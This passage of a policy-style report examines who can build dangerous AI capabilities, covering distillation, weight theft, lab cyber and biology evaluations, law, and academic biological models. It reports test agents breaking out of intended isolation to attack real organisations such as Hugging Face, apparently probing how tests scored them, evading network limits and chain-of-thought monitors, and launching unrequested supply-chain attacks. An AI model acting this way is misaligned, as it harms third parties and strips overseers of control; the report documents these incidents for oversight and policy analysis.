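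A developer can also imitate a model by training another model on its answers, which specialists call distillation. In 2023 a Stanford team spent under $600 to teach a small model that Meta had already trained to follow instructions, using 52,000 examples from an OpenAI model. Other researchers showed later that year that such imitations copied the original's style much better than its knowledge. DeepSeek had more success in 2025, when it used about 800,000 examples, most of them showing step-by-step reasoning, to pass on some of the skill of its R1 model to smaller models. Universities, open-source groups and rival companies can therefore imitate a model without having to copy its safeguards, but imitation works best for those who already have a strong model to start from.

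Hiring experienced engineers transfers tacit knowledge, such as which approaches to a large training run have failed. Ouagrham-Gormley found this kind of knowledge very important in weapons programmes. Such hiring is legal but requires very high salaries, which favours companies and rich states over universities. The new employer also needs enough compute to use the knowledge. Stanford HAI reports that the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States has fallen by 89% since 2017, so other countries may find it easier to keep or attract them.

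### Theft and RAND's security levels

Theft is the only way to obtain a closed frontier model without its developer controlling how it is used. A model the size of DeepSeek's would fit on a portable drive, but a thief would first have to get past the lab's defences.

RAND, an American research institute, set out five security levels in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024). Each level corresponds to the strongest kind of attacker a lab's defences could probably stop.

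| Level | Attackers it should stop | Rough budget for one attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | $1,000 |
| 2 | Skilled individuals looking for an easy target | $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | $1 million |
| 4 | Routine operations by leading state agencies | $10 million |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | $1 billion |

The jump from level 4 to level 5 is by far the largest. At level 5, the attacker may have a thousand specialists working for years with methods that nobody outside has seen. RAND judged that labs would need years, and help from national security agencies, to reach level 5 security.

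The labs have set themselves lower targets in their published policies. In February 2025, Google DeepMind recommended security in line with level 2 for models that could give serious help with biological or cyber attacks, and level 4 for models that could fully automate AI research. In May 2025, Anthropic introduced stronger protections designed to stop criminal groups and most other non-state attackers, but it did not claim that they would stop a state that singled it out. Outsiders can't easily check whether a lab meets its targets.

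Some critics think that states have already broken into the leading labs. Arnold (2025), in *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security*, repeats a description of the labs' security as "swiss cheese". He cites a report by the consultancy Gladstone AI, which concludes that Chinese intelligence can probably already reach important secrets, including model weights. That conclusion is a judgement, and neither Arnold nor the report identifies a frontier model that China has stolen. Arnold also mentions the indictment of a Chinese national over an alleged plot to steal AI technology from Google.

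For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 industry leaders, officials and other experts what would protect AI systems best. A national strategy to deter states from stealing or sabotaging AI ranked highest for importance. The list also included tamper-resistant hardware to hold model weights, and the paper calls for better vetting of staff with sensitive access. It argues that companies need government help because no company can defend itself alone against a determined state. Three authors disclose that they work for a firm that sells security testing to labs, but RAND's report had already reached much the same conclusion about the highest level.

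For now, a capable intelligence agency can plausibly steal a frontier model, but a small group probably can't unless one of its members works at the lab. If the thief publishes or sells the weights, the small group could get them without breaking in.

### What can be built with much less

Based on resources alone, a new general capability is most likely to appear first at one of a few commercial labs, probably in the United States. The American and Chinese governments could afford to compete, but they would need chips, power and experienced staff that companies already have, and a project of that size would be hard to hide. They could more easily obtain companies' systems through contracts, legal pressure or theft. Universities and open-source communities can't currently pay for a comparable training run, and lone actors are even further from being able to.

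Some narrow capabilities take much less computing power to build. AlphaFold 2, the DeepMind system that transformed the prediction of protein structures in 2020, trained for about eleven days on 128 processor cores. By rough arithmetic, Colossus could perform that many operations in under a minute at full speed. Biological design tools, which propose new proteins or genetic sequences, also often learn from specialised data instead of most of the internet, so a well-funded university group can train one. The group still needs good measurements and people who understand the biology, but it may have better access to both than a company that makes chatbots.

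## What dangerous capabilities have appeared in commercial labs, and what restrains the labs?

Commercial labs have the most compute, and in 2026 they published the strongest evidence of dangerous capabilities. The clearest case is hacking. OpenAI rates its models under a policy, the Preparedness Framework, which has two capability thresholds, High and Critical. In February it treated a model as High in cybersecurity for the first time, and seven months later it rated another model Critical. OpenAI ran most of the tests behind both ratings itself, so it matters which results outsiders checked.

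### OpenAI's two cyber ratings

OpenAI defines a model as High in cyber if it removes the bottlenecks that stop attackers from working on a large scale, for example by carrying out whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets or by automatically finding and exploiting useful software flaws. OpenAI studied past cyber incidents that caused severe harm and concluded that each had required three skills: finding advanced exploits, running an attack from start to finish, and doing so consistently. It chose one test for each skill, using professional hacking puzzles, a simulated network and real flaws in web applications.

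GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model released on 5 February 2026, was the first to pass all three. OpenAI had judged its predecessor too inconsistent, although the two models' scores on the web flaws were close (90% and 87%). OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the report on tests and safeguards released with the model, says the company had no definitive evidence that the model was High but was treating it as such as a precaution. The simulated networks in OpenAI's tests had no defenders who might notice an intruder and respond. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was less guarded, calling GPT-5.3-Codex "our first model that hits 'high' for cybersecurity" (Fortune, 2026).

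On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical ability in an unreleased model, GPT-6 Astra. It confirmed the rating on 1 September in *Path to Astra* (2026). A model is Critical if, without human help, it can find and exploit zero-days (flaws that the software's maker doesn't yet know about) in many well-defended critical systems, or if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on such a target from only a general instruction.

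Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench, a set of 41 known flaws in the program that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) concedes that this score may be too high, because Astra may have learned about old flaws in training. In one task, it failed to exploit the assigned flaw and succeeded by recalling a different one. OpenAI therefore built a second set from 20 flaws that became public after Astra's training data ended. Astra again did much better than the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two zero-days, which are flaws the software's developer doesn't yet know about.

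In the most demanding test, Astra attacked real software while OpenAI's experts supervised it for safety but could not give it ideas or steer its work. After 29 hours it had a working attack on a widely used browser, but the experts found that the copy it had attacked lacked some of the usual protections. Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release. In a separate trial, it turned an ordinary user's access to an operating system into full control in less than 12 hours.

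*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, provides a partial outside check. Irregular worked with OpenAI on the tests and gave Astra 226 challenges on real software and hardware, with no planted flaws. Astra solved 86 and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. Neither solved any of the seven hardest, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target.

Irregular's results confirm a large increase in ability but don't establish that Astra meets the definition of Critical. OpenAI's detailed results cover one browser and one operating system, while the definition refers to many systems, so the rating was partly a judgement, and probably a cautious one. Outsiders can't repeat the key trials because OpenAI is withholding the products' names, which is reasonable while the flaws may still be unfixed.

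### A British test of whole network attacks

The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, designed a simulated company network called The Last Ones to test whether a model can link many small steps into one attack. The attack has 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to complete takeover, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to finish it. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that this Anthropic model, announced in April 2026, was the first to complete the whole attack, which it did in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model.

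AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview completed the first network in six of ten attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in three. The newer Mythos version also completed a second network, Cooling Tower, which no model had solved before. Two competing labs had models that could complete the first network within a short time of each other, so the capability would still have appeared if Anthropic had held its model back.

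These networks are easier to attack than most real ones because the model starts with access, nobody is defending them, and setting off an alarm has no consequences. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company systems on its own once inside, but AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against good defences.

AISI also measures how long a human expert would need for the cyber tasks that models complete 80% of the time. In November 2025 it estimated that this time was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had shortened the estimated doubling time to 4.7 months, and both Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded that trend. The measure is close to its limit because AISI has only six tasks that take an expert eight hours or more, and the newest models solve nearly all of them.

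### Biology

Tacit knowledge was one of the main barriers in earlier biological weapons programmes, and OpenAI tests whether a model can supply some of it. Scientists with doctorates wrote down 52 laboratory procedures they had used, then described mistakes and the failed results. The model has to explain what went wrong. Astra scored 48%, or 63% after an adjustment for questions it refused, compared with OpenAI's threshold of 36%, the 80th percentile among 12 experts. Even with a good written answer, a novice might still be unable to repeat the experiment successfully.

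OpenAI treats Astra as High in biology, a level meant for models that could help a novice produce a known pathogen. The Critical level is for models that could help an expert create a new one. To test for Critical capability, OpenAI asked Astra to predict the results of unpublished experiments, such as how changes to a human protein would affect its function. Astra fell short of all four thresholds set for these tests, often by a wide margin, but OpenAI says the thresholds were hard to set and calls them preliminary.

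SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, tested Astra separately. Astra got the highest score SecureBio had seen on one virology test, but did slightly worse than GPT-5.6 Sol on a second test and clearly worse on a third. Anthropic reached a similar overall judgement about its model Mythos 5. It wrote in its June 2026 system card that the model without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers, but had not crossed CB-2, Anthropic's threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. Neither company has yet reported a model above its higher biological threshold.

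### Why labs know first

A model may gain abilities during training before anyone tests for them. OpenAI reached its first conclusion about Astra on the night of 6 August, after a few days of tests. Outsiders heard about the finding within a day because OpenAI chose to announce it. The company released the model on 3 September.

AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025), an essay on unreleased models, points out that the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all spent months inside their companies before release. In August 2025, OpenAI had a model that performed at gold-medal level in the most prestigious mathematics competition, and the company did not plan to release it for months. Some of this delay is useful because labs need time to test a model. The essay proposes that security firms use the same months to find and repair flaws before attackers get similar tools.

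Labs may also have commercial reasons to keep a model to themselves. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a report from the research group Apollo Research, argues that the most valuable use of an advanced model may be to do the work of AI researchers. Selling access would give competitors the same help, so a lab can extend its lead by keeping the model and using it to build a better one. Stix and colleagues therefore expect labs to use some models only internally, perhaps for as long as the models are in service. They acknowledge that little is publicly known about how labs use their models now.

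Models already do some of the work of AI research. Astra fixed 78% of a set of real bugs that had taken OpenAI's researchers hours or days to solve in their experiments. OpenAI still rates Astra below its High capability level for AI self-improvement, partly because it failed to fix the harder bugs and partly because the company's other tests involve only small training runs.

Testing a model just before release comes too late to prevent several dangers. *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, a short January 2025 article by METR, a non-profit that tests models, describes three. Thieves may steal the weights, employees may misuse the model, or the model may pursue goals that nobody intended, even during training. METR adds that the weights remain worth stealing even after a lab stops using the model. It recommends that labs test for dangerous capabilities before their staff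 use a model widely, and try to forecast those capabilities before training.

OpenAI adopted some of this for Astra. It encrypted the saved copies of the model, limited internal use at first, and required the model to pass tests of its behaviour before employees could use it more widely. Automated monitors, one of the main internal safeguards, read the model's written reasoning and alert people who can stop its work. Astra needs this monitoring more than GPT-5.6 Sol did, but OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that it is also harder to monitor. Astra has more control over what it writes in its reasoning, and when testers told it to evade the monitors during sabotage tasks, it sometimes succeeded. OpenAI found this mostly in tests where it had asked for evasion.

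### When test agents reached real systems

In the summer of 2026, several AI agents (models that can use software tools and act over many steps) attacked real organisations during tests. In the largest known case, OpenAI's agents were taking a cyber test called ExploitGym when they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-weight models. METR's investigation, published in August, found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, though OpenAI had believed they were isolated. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought they were mainly trying to work out how the test scored them.

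The attack took place on 11–13 July, and Hugging Face, the victim, announced it on 16 July. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company found out only on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. OpenAI and METR published detailed accounts on 26 August.

Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that three of its models, including Mythos 5 and one used only internally, had broken into the systems of three real organisations during cyber tests that the company had set up incorrectly. Anadolu Agency reported that the affected tests went back to April, so the public learned of the earliest problems more than three months after they happened. In October, MeriTalk (2026) described a New York Times report that Anthropic's agents had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through the US State Department's website during testing between May and August.

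Government testers at AISI made a similar mistake. They had given agents access to the open internet and disabled some safety filters to learn what attackers could do with them. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes how its security team noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July. The agents had been acting against real people and organisations. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, quotes the technical paper as counting 19 such instances across 122 attempts at two challenges, over about three days. In the most serious one, Mythos 5 opened a GitHub account and contacted the maintainer of a public software project as part of an attempted attack. The attempted attacks failed, and AISI knows of no real-world harm.

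In these cases, agents with a legitimate task went outside its limits. Nobody had stolen the models or asked them to attack the organisations they reached. These were small losses of control, and they happened during tests meant to reveal such dangers. The known damage fell far short of a catastrophe, and the conditions were unusual because testers had often removed safeguards that customers can't switch off. But a lab has to remove those safeguards to learn what a model can do, so the most dangerous version of a model exists mainly inside labs and test centres.

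To test whether Astra would behave better, OpenAI added tempting targets to the systems surrounding the hardest ExploitGym tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, went after these targets in 56% of the tests, while Astra never did. However, AISI (2026) reported on 28 September that, in simulations, Astra carried out unrequested supply-chain attacks (tampering with software that other people install) more often than earlier OpenAI models. According to The Next Web, it did so in 29.2% of runs with OpenAI's cyber filters switched off, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

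The two results can both be true, since a model may learn to leave one kind of target alone and still attack another. OpenAI had also designed its test around a failure it already knew about. On 9 September it revised the system card to warn that finding no failures in its tests doesn't show that Astra is reliable in other settings. The difference between the results is a good reason to let outsiders write their own tests instead of only repeating the lab's.

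### What pushes labs on, and what makes them stop

Labs need revenue to pay for their hardware, so every month of delay is expensive. The chance to automate research gives them another reason to hurry, because a small lead could grow. Competition also weakens security. AI Frontiers notes that keeping a model on isolated computers slows down a lab's staff, while work such as repairing shared open-source software benefits rivals who contributed nothing. A lab may therefore spend less on security than it would if all its competitors had to spend the same.

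Competition has already led Anthropic to weaken an important safety promise. In February 2026 it rewrote its safety policy, dropping its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. It would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). The change can be defended, since a pause by one careful lab may leave a less careful one ahead. But it also makes the commitment to pause weakest when competitors are close. Because the old pledge was voluntary, Anthropic could withdraw it without anyone's permission.

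Labs stopped some work later that year. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI paused some training, including some for Astra, for two weeks while it improved the isolation and monitoring of its systems. It held back larger training runs for longer and restarted the main one on 28 August. Anthropic said in a 31 August post that it had halted outside cyber tests and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks.

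On 20 September, after OpenAI's restart, an agent in training got past a network restriction and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI then stopped again, pausing training and other work in which its most capable models use tools, the Press Trust of India reported. It also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. According to Reuters, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

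These decisions delayed OpenAI's work and probably cost it money, so its restraint was real. But most of the pauses came after something had gone wrong, and the company decided for itself when it was safe to continue. The decision on GPT-6.1 is more encouraging because OpenAI acted on a test result before the public had the model.

A lab gives up less by restricting access than by pausing. OpenAI released Astra to the public but limited its most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers, and planned to give defenders wider access later. It also trained the model to resist jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get around safeguards. In a set of cyber jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The remaining 8.5% would still have to get past separate filters and account checks.

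Customers can push a lab to strengthen its safeguards or to loosen them. A company that lets an agent into its own network needs to trust that the agent will stay within its limits, which gives labs a commercial reason to prevent another incident like the one at Hugging Face. The same company will be annoyed if safeguards interrupt ordinary work. According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), OpenAI warned that Astra's protections might slow or stop legitimate tasks, including some unrelated to security. A lab under pressure from rivals will be tempted to loosen such protections, and its customers may welcome the change.

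### State and European law

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Its main requirements apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, which must publish a plan for assessing and managing catastrophic risks, and a report when they release a new frontier model. Catastrophic risks are those of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars in damage, from one incident. The law also protects employees who report serious dangers and sets penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

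SB 53 covers part of what happens before release. Large developers must address catastrophic risks from internal use in their plans and regularly send the state's emergency office a summary of their assessments of those risks. They must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent danger of death or serious injury. Most of the law's definition of such an incident requires that someone has died or been hurt or that a catastrophe has occurred, so a break-in like the one at Hugging Face may not count.

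New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, has similar requirements for safety plans but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. It creates an office in the state's financial regulator to oversee developers. Fines are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Illinois also has a frontier safety law, SB 315. None of these states requires a lab to get a licence before it trains a model.

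The European Union has stronger powers. Under its AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations is presumed to pose systemic risk. Its developer must test the model, reduce serious risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand documents, evaluate a model itself, and order a company to restrict or withdraw it. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

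These duties depend largely on a company placing its model on the European market, so a model that a lab uses only for its own research may fall outside them. Stix and colleagues were more hopeful after examining more than 20 American and European laws and proposals. They found that "deploy" could include internal use in most of them, and a few definitions included it explicitly. Companies and regulators could still argue about the meaning for years, long after a model has changed hands or gone out of date.

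### Washington's voluntary accord and unfinished bill

American federal policy still depends mostly on companies' cooperation. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test their models before release, in addition to earlier partnerships. On 29 September 2026, Donald Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord on internal controls, external auditors and board committees. Trump called it "morally binding", but no court can enforce it.

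Five days later Trump created a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy on AI. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it, and its members include the chair of the Federal Trade Commission and the Pentagon's chief technology officer, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). It has 120 days, until about 1 February 2027, to make recommendations. MeriTalk reported that Clayton has said labs are responsible if their products hack someone, and that the group is considering mandatory incident reports. Some members lead agencies that want to use these models, so they may find it awkward to restrain the companies that supply them.

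Congress could turn parts of the accord into law. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in July 2026, would require companies that train frontier models to publish information about them, plan for severe risks, report safety incidents and accept review by independent organisations. It would also move frontier safety rules from California, New York and Illinois to the federal government. The bill's Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte, hoped in September for a hearing in November and a vote in December (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). After the Hugging Face attack, another member of Congress wanted to add rules on containing models (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*).

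The bill had not become law by 1 December. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that its Democratic co-author, Lori Trahan, was rewriting it and might go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes. Her version would override only state laws that are weaker than the federal one. It would also require disclosure and audits when a lab uses AI to help build new AI with little human involvement, which would bring some internal deployment under federal rules for the first time. If the current Congress ends in January without passing the bill, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it. The stricter version may have a better chance in the new Congress because Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November.

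### The most dangerous setting or the most closely examined?

The case that labs are the main source of danger is strongest when dangerous capabilities first appear. Labs have the compute, and tests by OpenAI and AISI show abilities in the labs' newest models that earlier models lacked. Labs also hold the versions without safeguards, and at least two labs have lost control of agents during tests.

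One could reply that people know all this because labs are unusually open to inspection. OpenAI published its Critical rating, and Irregular, SecureBio, METR and AISI examined its models or mistakes. No intelligence agency has issued a comparable system card, so labs may look worse than state programmes only because they disclose more.

That objection is strong against any claim that labs are more careless than other organisations, since nobody has comparable records for the others. It is much weaker against the claim that new general capabilities appear in labs first, which rests on the labs' resources and on measured results. The labs' openness also has limits, because they choose what to publish and when, and OpenAI learned about its largest incident after the victim had announced it.

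## What dangerous capabilities can come from universities and small research groups?

Academic groups matter here mainly because they can afford to train specialised models for biology and chemistry. Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models* lists 1,196 biological models released since September 2024. Universities made most of these models whose origin Epoch AI could trace.

Reported training compute ranges from about 10^17 operations, roughly a day on one chip, to 10^24, which costs millions of dollars. Even the largest of these runs use about a hundredth of the compute of a frontier model. Epoch AI thinks a lack of good data limits progress more than a lack of compute does. However, companies are much more prominent among the 72 models that Epoch AI calls notable, partly because these include general-purpose models such as GPT-5.2. Epoch AI also had little information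 about the models drug companies build for their own use. Universities therefore clearly lead in the number of published models, but it is much less clear whether their models are more capable.

Few of these developers restrict access. About 58% of the models come with the code needed to run them, 46% with their training data and 23% with open weights, while 3.8% are available only through an API. If a model's weights are not published, a group that wants to use it may have to train it again, but this is affordable for a small model.

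### A drug-discovery model that proposed poisons

In 2022, Fabio Urbina and colleagues at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small company in North Carolina, showed how easily someone could turn a drug-discovery model towards harm. Their model proposed possible drugs and penalised any it predicted to be toxic. For a conference organised by a Swiss government laboratory, they changed the scoring to reward predicted toxicity instead. In under six hours, the model generated tens of thousands of candidates, including known chemical weapons and new molecules that it predicted would be more toxic. The team admitted that it had hardly thought about misuse before the invitation to the conference.

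Nobody made or tested any of the molecules, and the team withheld operational detail. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a review of cancer drug design, concludes that the exercise proved how easy the redirection was but not that the new molecules were as toxic as predicted. A poisoner would still have to make and deliver the substance. A state chemical weapons programme, with chemists who can make and test new candidates, would probably gain more from such a list than a cult like Aum Shinrikyo would.

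### Viruses designed with a genome model

The work on viruses went further because the researchers built what their models proposed. A team from Stanford University and the Arc Institute, a non-profit research institute in California, used Evo 1 and Evo 2 to design complete genomes for bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria. These models learn patterns in DNA much as a chatbot learns patterns in text. The team used ΦX174, a phage with only 11 genes that biologists have studied for decades, as a template, and targeted a harmless strain of the bacterium *E. coli*. They posted their results in September 2025 and published them in *Science* in August 2026 as *Generative design of bacteriophages with genome language models* (King, Driscoll and colleagues, 2026).

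The team trained the models further on about 15,000 genomes from the same virus family, generated thousands of new ones and filtered them by computer. They selected 302 and built 285 of them, of which 16 (5.6%) produced working viruses. Seven of the 16 had picked up mutations while being built or grown, and some of those mutations were essential. Designs close to a natural genome worked far more often than unusual ones. A mixture of the working viruses overcame two strains of *E. coli* that had become resistant to ΦX174, while a mixture of natural relatives failed.

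Evo 2's developers left viruses that infect eukaryotes (animals, plants, fungi and other organisms with complex cells) out of its original training data. King and colleagues report that, in earlier tests, this prevented the model from designing such viruses, including ones that infect people. But the developers also published Evo 2's weights, and Epoch AI warns that users of an open model can sometimes restore an excluded ability by training it on the missing kind of data. Nobody knows how much data that would take. Allison Berke of RAND told Scientific American (*Scientists are using AI to design new viruses. Should they be?*) that it is unclear whether a model would need data on influenza in particular to re-create the 1918 pandemic virus, or could do so from data on viral genomes in general. The second possibility would be much harder to guard against.

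Outside scientists disagreed about the danger. Jordi García Ojalvo, a systems biologist in Barcelona, thought the risk was lower than with chatbots, because few designs work and someone has to test each one in a laboratory (Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to generative design of bacteriophages with genome language models*). Simon Clarke, a microbiologist at the University of Reading, praised the team's restraint but saw no guarantee that others would be as careful. García Ojalvo's point is stronger for human viruses than for phages, because a working phage kills bacteria in a dish within hours, while no quick test can show whether a new virus would spread from person to person. The study is good evidence that a model can help write a small working genome, but Gavi's *AI‑designed viruses are a test of whether biosecurity can keep pace* rightly adds that it doesn't show that AI can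 design a pandemic virus.

### How many tools are dangerous?

In 2025, RAND Europe and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, compiled an index to assess the risks of biological AI tools. They found 1,131 tools from 76 countries, according to Zakaria's slides, *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools* (2026), though a later review, *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), gives the total as 1,107. They rated 57 of the most advanced. RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* reports that 13 received the top rating, Red, and 15 received Amber, which calls for case-by-case follow-up. The other 29 needed no immediate action.

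Eight of the 13 Red tools (61.5%) were fully open source. This share is high partly because the team rated tools on availability as well as capability. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* likewise attributes the tools' high misuse potential to both dangerous capabilities and accessibility. A better comparison might be with all 57 tools, of which 82.5% had at least one open component, though a tool with one open component may not be fully open.

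A Red rating also doesn't measure uplift. *We need more empirical research on biological AI model safety*, a forum post, points out that a catalogue can record a model's size and availability without showing what the model enables, and that larger biological models don't consistently outperform smaller ones. RAND calls existing assessments mostly static and descriptive. It is now developing a continuously updated version, with summaries for the public and detailed ratings only for trusted government users.

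Epoch AI found safeguards in only 3.2% of its 1,196 models, and over half of those were general-purpose frontier models. Of the frontier models, 95% had safeguards, compared with 1.4% of the specialised ones, or fewer than 20 models. Epoch AI's *Announcing expanded biology AI coverage* reported an earlier count of fewer than 3%. Many specialised models probably don't need safeguards, since about half of even the advanced tools in the RAND index called for no action. It is more worrying that only 2.5% of the models had a documented risk assessment, because without one a developer may not know whether its model needs safeguards.

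### Why researchers publish

An academic career depends on publishing first and being cited. A model that others can download attracts users, who cite it in their papers. In Epoch AI's survey, 58 models build on the ESM-2 family of protein models. Journals and funders also encourage authors to share code and data so that other scientists can check the results.

*HybridMolGen*, a paper on a model that designs drug molecules, is an ordinary example of how researchers weigh misuse against access. It acknowledges that the same method could produce toxic compounds or illegal drugs, and it describes filters against toxicity. It also promises to release the trained model with code that needs less than 16 gigabytes of memory, so that poorer institutions can use it. The motive is good, but the release would also put the model within reach of anyone with a good home computer. A group that holds its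 model back loses citations and can't stop a rival from releasing a similar one, so the unilateralist's curse is likely to arise here.

Researchers sometimes withhold sensitive data. A team led by Microsoft scientists found that AI-designed sequences for toxic proteins could get past the software that DNA suppliers use to check orders. The team worked on fixes before publishing, but an average of 3% of the potentially dangerous sequences still got through four common screening tools afterwards. Live Science's *AI can now be used to design brand-new viruses* reports that the team and the journal's reviewers restricted access to the sensitive data. Scientists who want it must apply to the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science, a neutral body that assesses each request. Other scientists can still check the work this way, though less conveniently.

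### Who reviews the research

University ethics boards exist mainly to protect people who take part in research. Under the US federal rule, they should not count the possible long-range effects of applying the knowledge gained as a research risk. A team that trains a model on public protein sequences usually has no human subjects, so it may never need a board's review.

The US government's 2024 policy on dual-use research addresses misuse directly. It covers federally funded work on listed pathogens and toxins when researchers can reasonably expect certain results, such as making the agent spread more easily or resist treatment. It also covers work that might make a pathogen more capable of causing a pandemic. The researcher and the university must identify such projects, and the funding agency must approve a plan to manage the risks.

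On 5 May 2025, the day before that policy took effect, Donald Trump signed an executive order on the safety of biological research. It suspended federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research", meaning work that could cause disease by making an infectious agent or toxin more harmful or more transmissible. It also ended such funding for work in countries like China and Iran, and gave the White House science office 120 days to revise or replace the 2024 policy. The deadline passed in early September 2025 without a replacement.

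These rules mostly don't cover purely computational work. The 2024 policy encourages, but doesn't require, universities to oversee models that could directly enable someone to design a dangerous pathogen. The 2025 order covers research on an infectious agent or toxin, and a file of sequences is neither. A group that trains and publishes a model would therefore normally fall outside both, while a group that built a dangerous design in a federally funded laboratory could come under them. A small company that funds its own work, as Urbina's could have done, has even fewer obligations under rules tied to federal grants.

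The gap remained in August 2026. Toby Webster of Sentinel Bio, a non-profit that funds biosecurity work, told Scientific American that developers of these models often lack official guidance and that the field is "running on a lot of goodwill". Berke thought American lawmakers were waiting for a shocking demonstration before acting.

### Voluntary promises and restricted access

In March 2024, more than 90 scientists who design proteins with AI published a set of voluntary commitments. They promised to avoid research likely to do overall harm, to help evaluate the risks of their tools and to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen orders. They did not promise to keep dangerous models private, and the commitments don't bind anyone who hasn't signed them. The signatories rely mostly on safeguards at the point where a digital design becomes a physical molecule. This is sensible because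 every design has to pass through that point, but screening is voluntary for many suppliers, and the Microsoft team's result shows that it can miss dangerous orders.

Doni Bloomfield, a law professor at Fordham University, and his colleagues propose intervening earlier, with tiers of access to training data. The tiers are modelled on the safety levels that confine the most dangerous pathogens to specially equipped laboratories. Most biological data would stay open. Developers would need permission to use data that could teach a model how to make a virus more transmissible, more virulent or better at evading immunity and treatment. This could work for data that laboratories haven't produced yet, but a government can't recall sequences that thousands of people have already downloaded.

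NTI, an American non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, proposes restricting the tools instead. Developers would assess a tool's risk, offer different levels of access and check that users are legitimate. Google DeepMind already limits AlphaProteo, its protein-design system, to selected researchers. A university group would find this harder, because it would have to run servers and vet users long after the grant that paid for the model had ended. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a paper on British AI policy, also describes a lighter option, in which governments start with risk assessments based on published literature and agree voluntary guidelines with industry. This would put little burden on researchers, but it would do nothing to stop a user with bad intentions.

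### Testing the case for openness

Defenders of open models argue that openness lets scientists find mistakes and helps people develop treatments and defences. They also argue that it adds little danger, because a design is useless without laboratory skill.

Open access benefits science. Marc Güell, who runs a synthetic biology laboratory in Barcelona, told the Science Media Centre that his group regularly uses the Arc team's tools. A small laboratory in a poorer country might never get permission under a restricted system. But the Microsoft case suggests that researchers can sometimes check results without everyone having all the data, at least when only a small part of it is dangerous. The argument that open models help defence is limited in a similar way, because a vaccine developer needs to use a good model but often doesn't need the right to retrain it on any virus.

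The argument that skill remains a barrier has better evidence behind it than its critics sometimes allow. An expert team started with one of the best-understood viruses in biology and still failed with about 94% of the designs it built. Ouagrham-Gormley's work on weapons programmes would lead us to expect such difficulty, and a novice would surely do worse. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Pellat, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) reviewed studies of biological tools and chatbots and found the research on their dangers still immature. Some of its authors worked for the AI developers Cohere and Mistral, which have an interest in that conclusion, but others have also pointed out the lack of direct tests.

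The need for skill, though, would not have held back the Soviet programme, or an insider with the training that investigators attributed to the sender of the anthrax letters. This barrier may also weaken. Zakaria argues that connecting biological tools to general-purpose AI could make them easier to misuse, because the AI can plan the work and automate repeated attempts. *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools*, a 2026 brief from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, addresses the same combination. An agent might run a design program for someone who couldn't operate it alone, although the person would still have to do the laboratory work.

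A developer who publishes a biological model because few people have the skill to misuse it is predicting that this will remain true, since the model will still be available if misuse becomes easier. Publishing most biological models is a reasonable risk, because they offer little to even a skilled attacker. For the few that could help make a human pathogen more dangerous, delaying publication means losing some citations and some useful research, but the developer can still publish later.

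## How do open-source communities change who has dangerous capabilities?

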